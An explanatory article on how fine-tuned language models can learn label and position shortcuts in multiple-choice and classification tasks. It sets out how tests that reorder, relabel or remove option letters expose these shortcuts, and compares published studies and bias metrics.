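# Label and position shortcuts in fine-tuned language models, and how reordering exposes them

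## How a language model is fine-tuned to answer with a label

A label or position shortcut is a rule by which a language model picks an answer by its letter or its place in the list instead of its content. A model can learn such a rule when developers train it on questions with labelled answers, and it may still score well on an ordinary test. The usual way to detect a shortcut is to reorder or relabel the options and check whether the model's choice follows the content.

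### From next-token prediction to fine-tuning

A language model is a neural network that takes text and returns a probability for every token (a word or piece of a word) that could come next. The network computes a score, called a logit, for each token in its vocabulary. The softmax function then turns the logits into probabilities by exponentiating each one and dividing by the sum of the exponentials. The textbook *Speech and Language Processing* (Jurafsky and Martin, 2026) gives an example with the prefix "So long and thanks for" and a vocabulary reduced to four words. Logits of 1.2, 0.9, 0.1 and −0.5 for "all", "the", "your" and "that" become probabilities of 0.44, 0.33, 0.15 and 0.08.

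Language models are trained using the cross-entropy loss, which measures how bad a prediction was. For a single token, it is minus the natural logarithm of the probability the model gave to the token that actually came next. If the model gave "all" a probability of 0.44 and "all" came next, the loss is −ln 0.44, or about 0.82. The probabilities of the other words don't appear in the formula and matter only because all the probabilities must add up to one. Gradient descent then shifts the network's weights, its adjustable numbers, slightly in the direction that lowers the loss. Pretraining repeats this over an enormous body of text.

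Fine-tuning trains the pretrained model further on a smaller set of new data. In supervised fine-tuning, each item pairs an input with the output the model should give. It is called "supervised" because each item comes with the correct answer (Jurafsky and Martin, 2025). Many of these pairs are made from older labelled datasets, using a template that puts the item's text into a prompt and the dataset's label into the answer slot.

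The loss function stays the same as in pretraining, with one practical change. Developers mask the prompt, so that, as *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) puts it in a chapter on instruction tuning, the model learns to predict responses and not user queries. *How Far Can Camels Go?* (2023), a study of training on open instruction datasets, gives the formula, which in slightly simplified notation is

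$$L = -\sum_j m_j \log p_\theta(t_j \mid t_{<j}), \qquad m_j = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if } t_j \text{ belongs to the answer} \\ 0 & \text{if } t_j \text{ belongs to the prompt.} \end{cases}$$

Here $t_j$ is the token at place $j$, $t_{<j}$ is everything before it, and $\theta$ stands for the weights. The loss has no terms for the prompt tokens, but the prompt still affects the prediction of every answer token.

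### One question, written out

Take a four-option question in the form that a fine-tuning set might contain:

```
Choose the correct option.
Question: Which planet is closest to the Sun?
Options:
A. Venus
B. Mercury
C. Earth
D. Mars
Answer:
```

The target is the single token `B`. Every token up to and including "Answer:" has weight zero, so the sum has one term left:

$$L = -\log p_\theta(\text{B} \mid x),$$

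where $x$ is the whole prompt. A model that spreads its probability evenly over the four letters has a loss of −ln 0.25, about 1.39. Once training has raised the probability of B to 0.9, the loss is about 0.11. (Some set-ups add an end-of-text token to the target. It is the same on every item, so it carries no information about which option is right.)

The loss depends only on the probability the model gives the correct letter, not on how the model computes it. One model might give B a probability of 0.9 because its weights connect Mercury with the innermost orbit and then pick out the letter beside "Mercury". Another might give B a probability of 0.9 on every question, whatever the options. Both models have the same loss on this item, and the word "Mercury" enters that loss only as part of the prompt. Only other items can distinguish the two models. On a question whose answer is D, the second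 model gives the correct letter a probability of at most 0.1, so its loss is at least 2.3.

Researchers do train models on the bare letter. In *Strengthened Symbol Binding Makes Large Language Models Reliable Multiple-Choice Selectors*, Xue, Hu and colleagues (2024) fine-tuned two sizes of Meta's LLaMA2 model this way, with a prompt much like the one above. They also tried a longer target, the letter followed by the option's text, which here would be "B. Mercury". This adds a loss term for each token of the text, but the letter still comes first, so its probability still depends only on the prompt.

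A target can also include reasoning. *MathShikkha* (2026) trained small models on the same Bangla mathematics problems with two kinds of target, either the final answer alone or a worked solution followed by the answer. In both cases, the loss covered only the response. When the target includes a worked solution, the loss also depends on the intermediate steps, so training can correct those as well as the final answer.

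### Label, content and position

The second line of the option list above has an option label (B, the symbol that names the option), option content (the word "Mercury"), and a position (second in the list). People tend to conflate label and position because B is always second in a normal list. In such a list, a preference for the symbol B and a preference for the second line produce identical answers.

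Separating an answer's label from its position requires printing the list in an unusual way. Mercury is the right answer in every row of this table, and only its label and position change.

| Options, in the order printed | Label of Mercury | Position of Mercury |
|---|---|---|
| A. Venus, B. Mercury, C. Earth, D. Mars | B | second |
| A. Venus, B. Earth, C. Mercury, D. Mars | C | third |
| A. Venus, C. Mercury, B. Earth, D. Mars | C | second |
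| A. Venus, C. Earth, B. Mercury, D. Mars | B | third |

Xue and colleagues open with a case like the second row. They moved the correct content from B to C, and the model still answered B, so its choice did not follow the content. Because B was still the second line, this case doesn't show whether the model was responding to the letter or the line. The third row would distinguish the two. A model that favours the letter B would pick Earth, while a model that favours the second line would pick Mercury, which happens to be correct.

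### Multiple-choice questions and fixed lists of classes

Experiments on these shortcuts use two types of task, multiple-choice questions and classification. In a multiple-choice task, each question has its own options, as in the planet question. In classification, the prompt lists the same classes for every input, and the model has to name the one that fits, such as "positive" or "negative" for a film review.

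Mechanically they are close to the same thing. Reif and Schwartz (2024), in *Beyond Performance*, drew 279 tasks of both types from one large benchmark, selecting those whose answers come from a predefined set such as "yes/no" or "A/B/C". In both cases they took as the model's prediction the label with the highest probability,

$$\hat{y} = \arg\max_{y \in Y} \; p(y \mid x, C),$$

where $Y$ is the set of allowed labels, $x$ is the input and $C$ is the rest of the prompt, with any instructions and worked examples. Where labels differ in their number of tokens, Reif and Schwartz adjusted the scores for length, since a longer label would otherwise tend to lose simply for having more probabilities to multiply.

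In multiple choice, the letter B has no fixed meaning. It names Mercury in one question and something unrelated in the next, so a model can only use it correctly by reading the list. In classification, the word "negative" names the same class every time, so a model could learn to link angry reviews directly to that word without using the list in the prompt, which works only as long as the list stays the same.

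People do change the list of categories in the prompt. *Llama Guard* (2023) describes a language model fine-tuned to screen conversations between people and AI systems. Its classes are the categories in a taxonomy of risks, and one of its stated aims is to adapt to different guidelines. The prompt template in *Nemotron 3.5 Content Safety Moderator* (2026) accepts either a list of categories or a custom policy from the user, and the model is told to name harmful categories from whichever one the prompt contains. Such a system is useful only to the extent that its output depends on the categories in the current prompt.

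Jurafsky and Martin give an in-between case, a sentiment prompt that offers "(P) Positive" and "(N) Negative". The classes are fixed, but the model answers with a letter, which is the first letter of the class name.

### LoRA, and training from a reward

Updating every weight of a large model is expensive, and many fine-tuning experiments use a cheaper method, low-rank adaptation or LoRA. Hu, Shen and colleagues (2021), in *LoRA*, proposed to freeze the pretrained weights and train a small correction beside them. If $W_0$ is one of the model's weight matrices, with $d$ rows and $k$ columns, the adapted model uses

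$$W = W_0 + BA,$$

where $B$ has $d$ rows and $r$ columns, $A$ has $r$ rows and $k$ columns, and the rank $r$ is much smaller than $d$ or $k$. (These letters are the conventional names of the matrices and have nothing to do with answer labels.) $B$ starts at zero, so before the first step the adapted model behaves exactly like the original. In practice a constant also scales the product $BA$. For a square matrix 4,096 wide, full fine-tuning would adjust about 16.8 million numbers; LoRA with rank 16, the rank that Xue and colleagues used, adjusts about 131,000, or 0.8% as many. On GPT-3, Hu and colleagues cut the count of trainable parameters by a factor of up to 10,000.

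There is some evidence that LoRA behaves much like ordinary fine-tuning, which makes it less likely that a shortcut found in a LoRA-trained model is a side effect of the method. Thinking Machines' *LoRA Without Regret*, a set of experiments on Llama 3 and Qwen3 models, found that LoRA matched full fine-tuning on small and medium-sized supervised datasets but fell behind when the dataset exceeded what the added matrices could store. It also did worse when applied only to the attention layers, where Hu and colleagues had applied it. However, the supervised experiments compared loss, and two models with the same loss can follow different rules, as the planet question showed. The result therefore doesn't rule out LoRA as the cause of a particular shortcut.

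Developers also train models by reinforcement learning. The model generates an answer, a program checks it, and the model receives a fixed positive reward if the answer is right and zero otherwise. *Tulu 3* (2024) introduced this method under the name "reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards", and *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) still describes it in the same terms. Here the model writes its own reasoning instead of copying a supplied answer, but the reward, like the loss on a single letter, depends on whether the answer is right and not on how the model reached it.

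### Chance accuracy and the held-out test set

Accuracy is the share of items a model gets right, and it means little without a baseline. Chance accuracy is the expected accuracy of guessing uniformly at random, or $1/K$ with $K$ options. This is 25% on MMLU, a widely used benchmark of 15,908 four-option questions in 57 subjects, and 20% on a five-option benchmark such as CommonsenseQA.

A guesser who always gives the same letter scores the share of answers with that letter, which can be well above one in $K$. If 40% of the answers in a test are B, always answering B scores 40% with no knowledge. The problem can be much worse in classification, where one class is often far more common than the rest. In a balanced test set, each label is correct equally often, so every constant answer scores exactly chance.

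The other standard precaution is to test the model on items it did not train on. Researchers usually split one collection of items at random, train on the larger part and keep the rest as a held-out test set. This guards against a model that has only memorized its training items. It can fail if test items leak into training, and Jurafsky and Martin point out that MMLU is on the web, where pretraining data come from. Even if no test items leak, there is a kind of failure that this split cannot detect.

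### Shortcuts, and why a held-out set misses them

A shortcut is a rule that fits the training data by relying on an incidental regularity, and that fails once the regularity is gone. *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues, 2020) illustrates this with a small network trained to tell pictures of stars from pictures of moons. In the training pictures, the stars were always at the top right or bottom left, and the moons at the top left or bottom right. The network did very well on new pictures with the same arrangement. When the researchers broke the link between shape and location, it dropped to random guessing, because it had learned the locations and nothing usable about the shapes.

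At least three rules would have solved the original task: classifying by shape, by location, or by the number of white pixels, since the moons were smaller. Nothing in the training pictures marks one of these as the right rule. Geirhos and colleagues also argue that people bring their own judgement of which rule is intended to the data. There is little doubt about the intended rule for the planet question, but the loss still doesn't specify it.

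A random split into training and held-out sets cannot expose a position shortcut, because both sets contain the same regularity. If the correct answer is always listed second, under the letter B, in a set of 10,000 four-option questions, it is also B in any 1,000 held out at random. A model that always answers B then scores 100% on the held-out set, as does a model that answers every question correctly from its content. A larger held-out set would not help, because two rules that give the same answer on every item the source can produce get the same score on any sample from it. If the rules differ on only 1% of items, their expected scores differ by at most one percentage point. Shuffling the options so that each letter is correct equally often lowers the score of the model that always answers B to 25%, while the other model still scores 100%.

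Real regularities are rarely so complete, and a model rarely relies on one for everything. Suppose B is the correct answer to 70% of the questions in both the training and held-out sets. The model can work out half of the questions, whichever letter is correct, and answers B on the rest. It gets 70% of those right, so its held-out accuracy is 85%. On equally hard questions where each of the four letters is correct equally often, its accuracy would be 62.5%. The 85% correctly estimates how the model will do on more questions from the same source, but 22.5 points of it come from the question writer's tendency to make B the correct answer.

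## Four ways to give the right label without doing the task

A fine-tuned model that defaults to B when it cannot work out a question may be choosing the letter B, the second option in the list, or something else. Its answers to ordinary questions look the same in each case. At least four habits can produce the right label, and they fail under different changes to the prompt.

### The four habits

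Label bias is a preference for one label that does not depend on the input. A model with a strong bias towards B answers B to the planet question, to a question about the French Revolution and to a string of random words. Word frequency may contribute. For example, "A" might occur more often in English text than "D" (*Benchmarking the Pedagogical Knowledge of Large Language Models*, 2025).

Position bias is a preference for options in a particular place in the list, regardless of their content or symbols. A model with this bias picks Mercury because it is on the second line, and would still pick the second line if the options were numbered or had no symbols.

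Item memorisation is recalling the stored answer to a particular training item without working it out. The stored answer can be a letter ("for this question, B") or the content of an option ("for this question, Mercury"), and editing the prompt affects the two very differently.

A fixed label mapping is a learned link between a label and a class that persists when the prompt redefines the label. It can form only if the label keeps the same meaning throughout training, so it mostly concerns classification. For example, a model with this mapping correctly classifies an angry film review as negative, but then writes the label that meant "negative" in training instead of the one that means it now. The model fails at symbol binding, the ability to connect each option's content with its label in the current prompt.

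Real models mix these shortcuts. Nowak, Cadet and Chin (2026), in *ABCD*, wrote 1,000 four-option questions out of random words and picked a "correct" answer for each at random, so chance accuracy was about 25%. They put five worked examples in the prompt and, in most runs, moved the correct answer to the same position in the examples and the test question. All 13 open models averaged at least 40%, and some had medians above 95%. Some models referred to the example answers in their reasoning. The models took the pattern from the prompt, not from training, and a researcher who includes worked examples can easily mistake this for a label or position bias.

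### One question, six changes

Suppose a fine-tuning set contains many questions about the same four planets, always printed as A. Venus, B. Mercury, C. Earth, D. Mars. Each letter then stands for one planet, so any of the habits can arise. Five hypothetical models, each with only one habit, all answer B to "Which planet is closest to the Sun?" The table gives their answers after a single change.

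| Change | Correct answer | Label bias (B) | Position bias (second) | Remembered letter (B) | Remembered content (Mercury) | Fixed mapping (Mercury is B) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Move contents: A. Venus, B. Earth, C. Mercury, D. Mars | C | B, wrong | B, wrong | B, wrong | C, right | B, wrong |
| Reorder symbols: A. Venus, C. Mercury, B. Earth, D. Mars | C | B, wrong | C, right | B, wrong | C, right | B, wrong |
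| Neutral symbols: @ Venus, & Mercury, # Earth, % Mars | & | no B available | &, right | no B available | &, right | no B available |
| Reword: "Which planet orbits nearest the Sun?" | B | B, right | B, right | B, if recall survives | B, if recall survives | B, right |
| Alter: "Which planet is farthest from the Sun?" | D | B, wrong | B, wrong | B, wrong, if it still triggers recall | B, wrong, if it still triggers recall | D, right |
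| Redefine: the planets in their usual order without letters, then "Write A for Venus, C for Mercury, B for Earth, D for Mars" | C | B, wrong | C, right | B, wrong | C, right | B, wrong |

Moving the contents exposes every shortcut except a remembered content, but it doesn't show which of the others the model uses. Reordering the symbols identifies position bias. Changing the question identifies the fixed mapping, because a model that uses it works out that the answer is Mars, and D is still the label for Mars.

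For a single list, redefining the labels gives the same pattern as reordering the symbols. A legend that defines the labels is more useful in classification, where the prompt can state the meanings once and then swap them. *Auditing Question-Order Effects in Large Language Models with the QQ Equality* (2026) uses this method on two-option survey questions. Each prompt opens with a two-line legend, in which A stands for the first answer in one run and the second in the other. A model that uses the legend should give the same answer in both runs, so its letter should change.

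### Remembering the letter or the content

In the table, a remembered letter looks almost the same as a label bias, but the model's answers to other questions distinguish them. If each letter is correct for 250 of 1,000 training questions, a model that always answers B scores 25%, while a model that has stored the letter for every question scores 100%. The second model also gives each letter equally often, so a count of its answers shows no label bias.

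If the text of every correct answer moves one letter along, from A to B, B to C, C to D and D to A, the model that always answers B still scores 25%, because the set is still balanced. The model that memorized the letter for each question scores 0%. After such a move, a score well below chance on a balanced set therefore suggests that a model has memorized letters.

A model that has memorized the text of each correct answer scores 100% both before and after the options are reordered. It would score the same with any of the 24 possible orders of four options, with scrambled letters, or with dashes for labels, because none of these changes alters the question or the text of the correct answer. Reordering tests can therefore rule out that a model is answering from an option's letter or position, but not that it is answering from memory.

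Telling a memorized answer from knowledge of the subject requires changing the question, and even then the boundary is a little blurred. A model that has learned from thousands of texts that Mercury is the innermost planet is also retrieving something. The difference is what triggers the retrieval. Knowledge of the planets' orbits helps answer "Which planet has the shortest year?" and "Which planet is second from the Sun?", but an answer memorized for one question does not.

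### Preferring D, or preferring the last option

A simple model of the preferences shows why label and position are so hard to pull apart. Let the score of an option be

$$s = u(c) + a_\ell + b_i,$$

where $u(c)$ is how well the content $c$ fits the question, $a_\ell$ is the model's preference for the label $\ell$, and $b_i$ is its preference for position $i$. The model picks the option with the highest score. In a normal list, D is always fourth, so $a_D$ and $b_4$ only ever appear as the sum $a_D + b_4$. Add 1 to $a_D$ and subtract 1 from $b_4$, and the answer to every normally printed question stays the same. Testing all 24 orders of the contents doesn't help, because D is still fourth in every one of them.

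Many published tests cannot separate the effect of the label from the effect of position. *Benchmarking the Pedagogical Knowledge of Large Language Models* moved the correct answer to each position in turn and found that some models avoided D, but it acknowledges this limitation. Li, Li and colleagues (2026), in *On the Position Bias of Large Language Models*, ran the same kind of test on newer models, always with the letters in alphabetical order. When the models answered directly and without examples, moving the correct answer changed accuracy by up to 15.3 points for Qwen3-1.7B and 3.6 points for GPT-5.2. Li and colleagues call this position bias, but they measured the combined effect of letter and position.

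Adding a fifth option, E, separates a preference for the last option from a preference for the letter D. A model that prefers the last option now picks E, while one that prefers the letter D still picks D. A model that prefers the fourth line also still picks D, so the researcher has to print the letters out of order or remove them to tell those two preferences apart.

### Shuffling and removing the letters

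In *Large Language Models Are Not Robust Multiple Choice Selectors*, Zheng, Zhou and colleagues (2023) tested 20 models on MMLU, CommonsenseQA and ARC, a set of school science questions. The models included the Llama, Llama 2, Vicuna and Falcon families and the June 2023 version of GPT-3.5-turbo. To measure bias toward particular answer letters, they grouped the questions by correct letter and took the standard deviation of the model's accuracy across the groups. A model with no preference for any letter should do about equally well in every group, so its standard deviation should be near zero.

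In the shuffling experiment, the researchers printed the letters in a random order, such as B, D, A, C, so B could be on any line. A preference for the second line then no longer helps B more than any other letter, so any remaining spread should come from the letters. In the removal experiment, they took the letters out and asked for the content of the answer, so any remaining spread should come from position.

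For GPT-3.5-turbo, shuffling changed the spread only slightly, from 5.5 to 5.1 points on MMLU and from 3.3 to 3.7 on ARC. Removing the letters cut it to 1.0 on MMLU and 0.6 on ARC. Across all 20 models, removing the letters lowered the spread by an average of 6.4 points on MMLU, 5.1 on ARC and 6.2 on CommonsenseQA. Zheng and colleagues concluded that label preference (which they call "token bias") is the main cause, and that position bias exists but varies irregularly with the model and the task.

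There were exceptions on MMLU, where removing the letters raised the spread of Llama 2 13B from 7.5 to 9.6 and that of Llama 2 70B from 4.1 to 4.9. Zheng and colleagues suggest that label and position preferences may have been cancelling each other out in these models. The simple score model above allows this, since $a_D$ can be positive while $b_4$ is negative. Because the preferences can cancel, a small spread on normal prompts doesn't show that both are small.

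Removing the letters also changes how the models answer, which is another problem. The open models' answer had been the most probable letter, but without letters it was the option whose content had the highest probability after an adjustment for length. GPT-3.5-turbo had to write out the whole option when there were no letters. So the fall in the spread could come from the missing letters, the new way of answering, or both.

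### The same experiment on other models, and rare symbols

In *When Benchmarks are Targets*, Alzahrani, Alyahya and colleagues (2024) studied why small edits to a benchmark change the order of models on a leaderboard. They repeated the shuffling experiment on 11 open models from 2023 in the Llama 2, Mistral, Yi and phi families, moving each letter together with its content, which also breaks the link between B and the second line.

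The results were much less consistent. Llama 2 70B matched the earlier finding, with a spread of 3.2 before and 3.3 after. But the spread rose from 8.5 to 23.7 for Llama 2 7B and fell from 11.0 to 1.9 for the chat version of Llama 2 70B. By Zheng and colleagues' reasoning, the chat model's lean came mostly from position. Alternatively, the strange-looking list may have changed how the models behave in general. All 11 lost accuracy, by 1.3 to 9.7 points.

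Both groups accept that models favour particular labels, but they disagree about whether scrambling the letters removes the effect of position and leaves the label preference unchanged. Zheng and colleagues assumed that it does, although they acknowledged that scrambling makes the prompt less natural. Alzahrani and colleagues called the experiment inconclusive because the change in spread varied so widely between models. In the score model, the assumption is that $a_\ell$ and $b_i$ add, and that $a_B$ is the same whether or not B comes after A. If a model instead favours the combination of B and the second line, there is no single correct way to divide that preference between letter and position.

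Alzahrani and colleagues then replaced the letters with œ, §, ü and a Cyrillic letter, which are rare in text and have no natural order. If the models had only carried over a bias toward A or B, this should have reduced the spread. On the full MMLU, the spread rose or stayed level in all 11 models, and in phi-2 it rose from 4.0 to 39.1. Symbols that look neutral to people can evidently still bias a model's answers, which is a practical problem for the third row of the table above.

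They also shuffled the rare symbols while leaving the contents in place. The spread fell by 13.8 points in the chat version of Llama 2 70B, stayed the same in Yi-6B and rose by 2.8 points in Llama 2 7B. They concluded that bias changes unpredictably even with rare symbols. However, this part used only three MMLU subjects of 100 questions each, or about 25 questions per symbol in each subject. An accuracy of 40% on 25 questions has a standard error of about 10 points, so some of the unpredictability is probably noise. The rise on the full benchmark is much more reliable because it was measured on over 14,000 questions.

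In another experiment, Alzahrani and colleagues left the letters in the prompt but scored the models on the content of each option. The spread fell in nine of the 11 models, for example from 16.1 to 3.5 in the chat version of Llama 2 7B. This fits a label preference that acts when the model has to produce a letter, but it also means that the removal experiment doesn't isolate the effect of seeing letters in the list. They say that they could not measure how much each source of bias contributes.

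### Reversing one thing at a time

*Unveiling Selection Biases* (Wei, Wu and colleagues, 2024) used a cleaner design and got a different answer. The researchers asked each question twice and counted how often the model's choice changed. In the second prompt they reversed the letters alone, the whole lines with each letter still attached to its content, or the contents alone. A pure label preference changes the choice in the first case but not the second, and a pure position preference does the opposite. The letters read D, C, B, A down the page in both of these cases, so the two lists look equally odd. The table shows each version of the second prompt for the planet question, with the share of MMLU questions on which each model's choice changed.

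| Second prompt | PaLM 2 | Gemini Pro | GPT-3.5 | Llama 2 70B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Letters reversed: D. Venus, C. Mercury, B. Earth, A. Mars | 15.9% | 19.0% | 24.2% | 55.1% |
| Lines reversed: D. Mars, C. Earth, B. Mercury, A. Venus | 25.6% | 32.1% | 31.0% | 49.6% |
| Contents reversed: A. Mars, B. Earth, C. Mercury, D. Venus | 32.1% | 36.3% | 28.8% | 42.6% |

PaLM 2, Gemini Pro and GPT-3.5 were more sensitive to order than to letters in 17 of 18 model-benchmark combinations. The Llama 2 chat models showed no consistent pattern. This study and that of Zheng and colleagues both tested GPT-3.5-turbo, in versions five months apart, and found opposite results.

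Both groups may be right, because they measured different things. Zheng and colleagues measured how each change to the prompt affected the lean towards some letters, while Wei and colleagues measured how often the choice changed. Reversing the order could change many answers without favouring any one line, if about as many moved up the list as down. In *One Bias Score, Two Factors*, Park and Lee (2026) show that the two quantities vary differently. Across 41 model versions, the share of questions with a changed answer closely followed accuracy, while the lean of the changed answers followed the model's estimated preference among the letters. Letters might therefore set the direction of the lean while order accounts for most of the changes, though this is a conjecture. Wei and colleagues also counted how often each model chose each letter, and on ARC most models leaned towards C. But they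 counted only on normally printed lists, where C is always third, so the lean could be towards either the letter or the position.

### Newer attempts

In *Prompt Architecture Induces Methodological Artifacts in Large Language Models*, Melanie Brucks and Olivier Toubia varied order and label independently and found that both biased the choices of GPT-3, GPT-4 and Llama 3.1. According to Columbia Business School, where both work, the models consistently favoured the first option whatever its label. *GYROval* (2026) reports that GPT-4 chose the same slot up to 91.67% of the time in one set of 32 prompt variants. The tasks were similarity judgements, which probably leave more room for a preference than factual questions do.

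Nowak and colleagues ran the closest thing to a removal experiment on recent models. They replaced all four option letters with identical dashes, asked for the full text of the answer, and measured how much accuracy varied as the correct option changed position. The fairest comparison is on GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, because they left the worked examples unchanged there. The variance fell in nine of 13 models and by about half on average, but it tripled in Qwen3-14B. As in 2023, changing the labels also changed how the models answered. Still, considerable variation remained with no letters to prefer, so label preference can't be the whole explanation.

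Recent classifiers are sensitive to order too. *Are LLMs Positionally Consistent Ordinal Classifiers?* (2026) reports that reversing the list of labels in the prompt changed between 8.5% and 19.5% of predictions, with GPT-5.4 at the low end. A pure preference for certain labels would not produce these changes, as long as each label keeps its meaning.

The large study by Ok and colleagues does not settle whether label or position preference dominates. The changed answers leaned strongly towards the letters that each model seemed to prefer, but the letters were always in alphabetical order, so a letter preference was also a position preference, as Ok and colleagues note. *GYROval* still describes the direction of option bias as disputed. The claim that label preference dominates therefore rests mainly on models from 2023. Finding out which preference a particular fine-tuned model has acquired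 requires testing it with its letters out of order.

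## Tests that reorder options or labels, and what they prove

Researchers measure the effect of option order in several ways, and two measures can give very different pictures of the same model. What each one responds to is easiest to see on a model whose behaviour is completely known. Suppose a model answers A to every question, on a balanced test set of four-option questions. Its accuracy is 25%, the same as chance. (The letters stay in alphabetical order in all the measures below, so "a preference for A" could also be a preference for the first option.)

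### Six measures and a model that always answers A

The answer-moving test puts every correct answer under A and runs the whole test set, then does the same for each of the other letters. If $\mathrm{Acc}_0$ is the accuracy in the original order and $\mathrm{Acc}_\ell$ the accuracy with every correct answer under letter $\ell$, the mean absolute change is

$$\Delta = \frac{1}{K}\sum_{\ell} \left|\mathrm{Acc}_\ell - \mathrm{Acc}_0\right|.$$

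The always-A model scores 100% when the correct answers are all under A and 0% otherwise. These scores differ from 25% by 75, 25, 25 and 25 points, so $\Delta$ is 37.5 points. Real models have a much smaller $\Delta$. When Zheng and colleagues ran this test on MMLU in 2023, GPT-3.5-turbo scored 67.2% with the original order and between 60.9% (answers under D) and 74.2% (under C) after reordering, which makes $\Delta$ 4.1 points. For the instruction-tuned Falcon 40B, $\Delta$ was 11.9 points, with scores from 38.3% under A to 69.1% under D. The average doesn't show which positions raised or lowered accuracy, so the four separate accuracies are worth reporting too.

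Plurality agreement measures whether a model sticks to one content. *Leveraging Large Language Models for Multiple Choice Question Answering* (2022) introduced it, and Xue and colleagues used it to compare fine-tuned models. The researcher asks a question in all $K!$ orders and finds the content the model picks most often:

$$\mathrm{PPA}(q) = \max_c \frac{n_c(q)}{K!},$$

where $n_c(q)$ is the number of orders in which the model picks content $c$. With four options there are 24 orders, and each content is under A in six of them, so the always-A model gets 6/24, or 0.25. No model can score lower. Even random guessing gives about 0.36, because one content usually comes out ahead by luck.

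Asking every question 24 times is expensive, and with five options it takes 120 prompts. The flip rate usually needs only the $K$ cyclic rotations, in which each content moves along one place at a time and visits every letter once. Ok and colleagues define it as

$$\mathrm{FL} = \frac{1}{N}\,\bigl|\{q : \text{the chosen content changes between rotations}\}\bigr|,$$

where $N$ is the number of questions. One of their examples asks which type of energy a radiator gives off, with the options heat, light, solar and electrical. Phi-3-mini answered A in all four rotations. Its letter never changed, but it had chosen heat, electrical, solar and light in turn, so the question counts as a flip. The always-A model flips on 100% of questions.

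High accuracy limits the flip rate, so a low flip rate on an easy test is partly a result of the accuracy. If a model's answer to a question flips, it is wrong in at least one rotation. The flip rate can therefore be at most $K(1-A)$, where $K$ is the number of rotations and $A$ is the average accuracy over them. With four options and 95% accuracy, the limit is 20%.

The predicted-label distribution is the share of answers that go to each letter. On a balanced four-option test set, a model with no preference gives each letter about 25% of the time, while a model that always answers A gives it 100% of the time. Zheng and colleagues tested GPT-3.5-turbo on 1,000 MMLU questions with 250 correct answers per letter, and it chose A 22.5% of the time, B 25.6%, C 32.3% and D 19.6%. The test set has to be balanced because otherwise even a perfect model gives uneven counts.

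Reif and Schwartz use two further measures. The relative standard deviation of class accuracy takes the accuracy $acc_i$ on the questions whose correct label is $i$, and divides the spread of these figures by the overall accuracy:

$$\mathrm{RSD} = \frac{1}{acc}\sqrt{\frac{1}{K}\sum_{i=1}^{K}(acc_i - acc)^2}.$$

For the always-A model the class accuracies are 1, 0, 0 and 0. Their standard deviation around 0.25 is 0.433, so the RSD is 1.73. BiasScore uses the model's probabilities instead of its answers:

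$$\mathrm{BiasScore} = \frac{1}{2}\sum_{y}\left|\bar p(y) - \frac{1}{K}\right|.$$

Reif and Schwartz compute $\bar p(y)$ by grouping the questions by correct label, averaging the probability of label $y$ within each group, and then averaging the group results, so an uneven mix of correct labels doesn't distort the result. If the always-A model gives A a probability of 1, its BiasScore is ½(0.75 + 3 × 0.25), or 0.75.

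A model can have a low BiasScore and a high RSD. If it gives A a probability of 0.28 on every question and each other letter 0.24, its BiasScore is only 0.03, but its RSD is 1.73 because it always picks A. A model can also have a high BiasScore and a low RSD if its probabilities lean strongly toward one letter but the correct answer still gets the highest probability. The lean then shows up in its answers only on harder questions. Reif and Schwartz recommend reporting both measures.

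### What one balanced score hides

Few models answer A to everything. Suppose instead that a model knows a share $k$ of the questions, whichever letter is correct, and answers A on the rest. On a balanced set, A is right for a quarter of the questions it doesn't know, so

$$\text{accuracy} = k + \frac{1-k}{4}.$$

It also answers A on a quarter of the questions it knows, so its share of A answers is

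$$\frac{k}{4} + (1-k) = 1 - 0.75k.$$

With $k = 0.6$, the model answers A 55% of the time and its accuracy is 70%, which averages 100% on questions whose answer is A and 60% on all the others. A second model that knew the same 60% and guessed evenly on the rest would also score 70%, but its accuracy would be 70% whichever letter is correct. The table gives the expected scores on a large test set, assuming that a model is fully confident when it knows the answer or defaults to A, and gives all options equal probability when it guesses.

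| Measure | Always A | Always guesses | Knows 60%, else A | Knows 60%, else guesses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy, balanced set | 25% | 25% | 70% | 70% |
| Accuracy where A is correct | 100% | 25% | 100% | 70% |
| Accuracy elsewhere | 0% | 25% | 60% | 70% |
| Mean absolute change | 37.5 points | 0 | 15 points | 0 |
| Plurality agreement | 0.25 | 0.36 | 0.70 | 0.74 |
| Flip rate | 100% | 98% | 40% | 39% |
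| Share of A answers | 100% | 25% | 55% | 25% |
| RSD | 1.73 | 0 | 0.25 | 0 |
| BiasScore | 0.75 | 0 | 0.30 | 0 |

Flip rate and plurality agreement are nearly the same for the last two models, although one has a strong preference and the other guesses. Both metrics measure whether a model's answer stays the same after reordering, and guessing also makes the answer change. A model that always picks the same wrong content gets a perfect score on both.

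The preference need not be for a single letter. If the model answers $\ell$ with probability $\pi_\ell$ on the questions it doesn't know, then

$$\mathrm{Acc}_\ell = k + (1-k)\,\pi_\ell.$$

Because the $\pi_\ell$ add up to one, average accuracy over the four letters is always $k + (1-k)/4$. In this model, accuracy on a balanced set therefore contains no information about the preference.

The formula can also be used to estimate what a model knows and how it guesses from its measured accuracy. Zheng and colleagues measured accuracies of 68.2%, 54.1%, 50.1% and 41.2% for Llama 30B when the correct answers were all under A, B, C and D respectively. These fit a model that knows 38% of the questions and otherwise answers A 49% of the time, B 26%, C 20% and D 5%. On a balanced sample, such a model would choose the four letters about 40%, 26%, 22% and 13% of the time. The measured shares were 34.6%,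 27.3%, 22.3% and 15.8%, which are in the same order but less uneven. This is probably because models partly know the answers to many questions. A mild preference for A then helps a correct A that already seemed plausible more than a wrong A that did not.

### From a fall in accuracy to a learned shortcut

Suppose a developer fine-tunes a model, shuffles the options in the test set and sees accuracy fall from 85% to 62.5%. The obvious conclusion is that fine-tuning taught the model a shortcut, but it needs all of these premises:

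1. The fall is larger than the measurement itself would produce.
2. Shuffling left the questions as easy as before.
3. The model's answers changed because it favours a label or position, and not just because it was undecided.
4. The altered prompts did not create that preference.
5. The model did not already have the preference before fine-tuning.

A preference also lowers accuracy under random shuffling only if the original test favoured it. If the correct answers were already placed at random, shuffling them again doesn't change the expected accuracy of any model that hasn't memorised the items. The always-A model scores 25% both times. So if accuracy doesn't change after shuffling a balanced test, the model may still have a preference, and if accuracy falls a lot, the fall needs another explanation.

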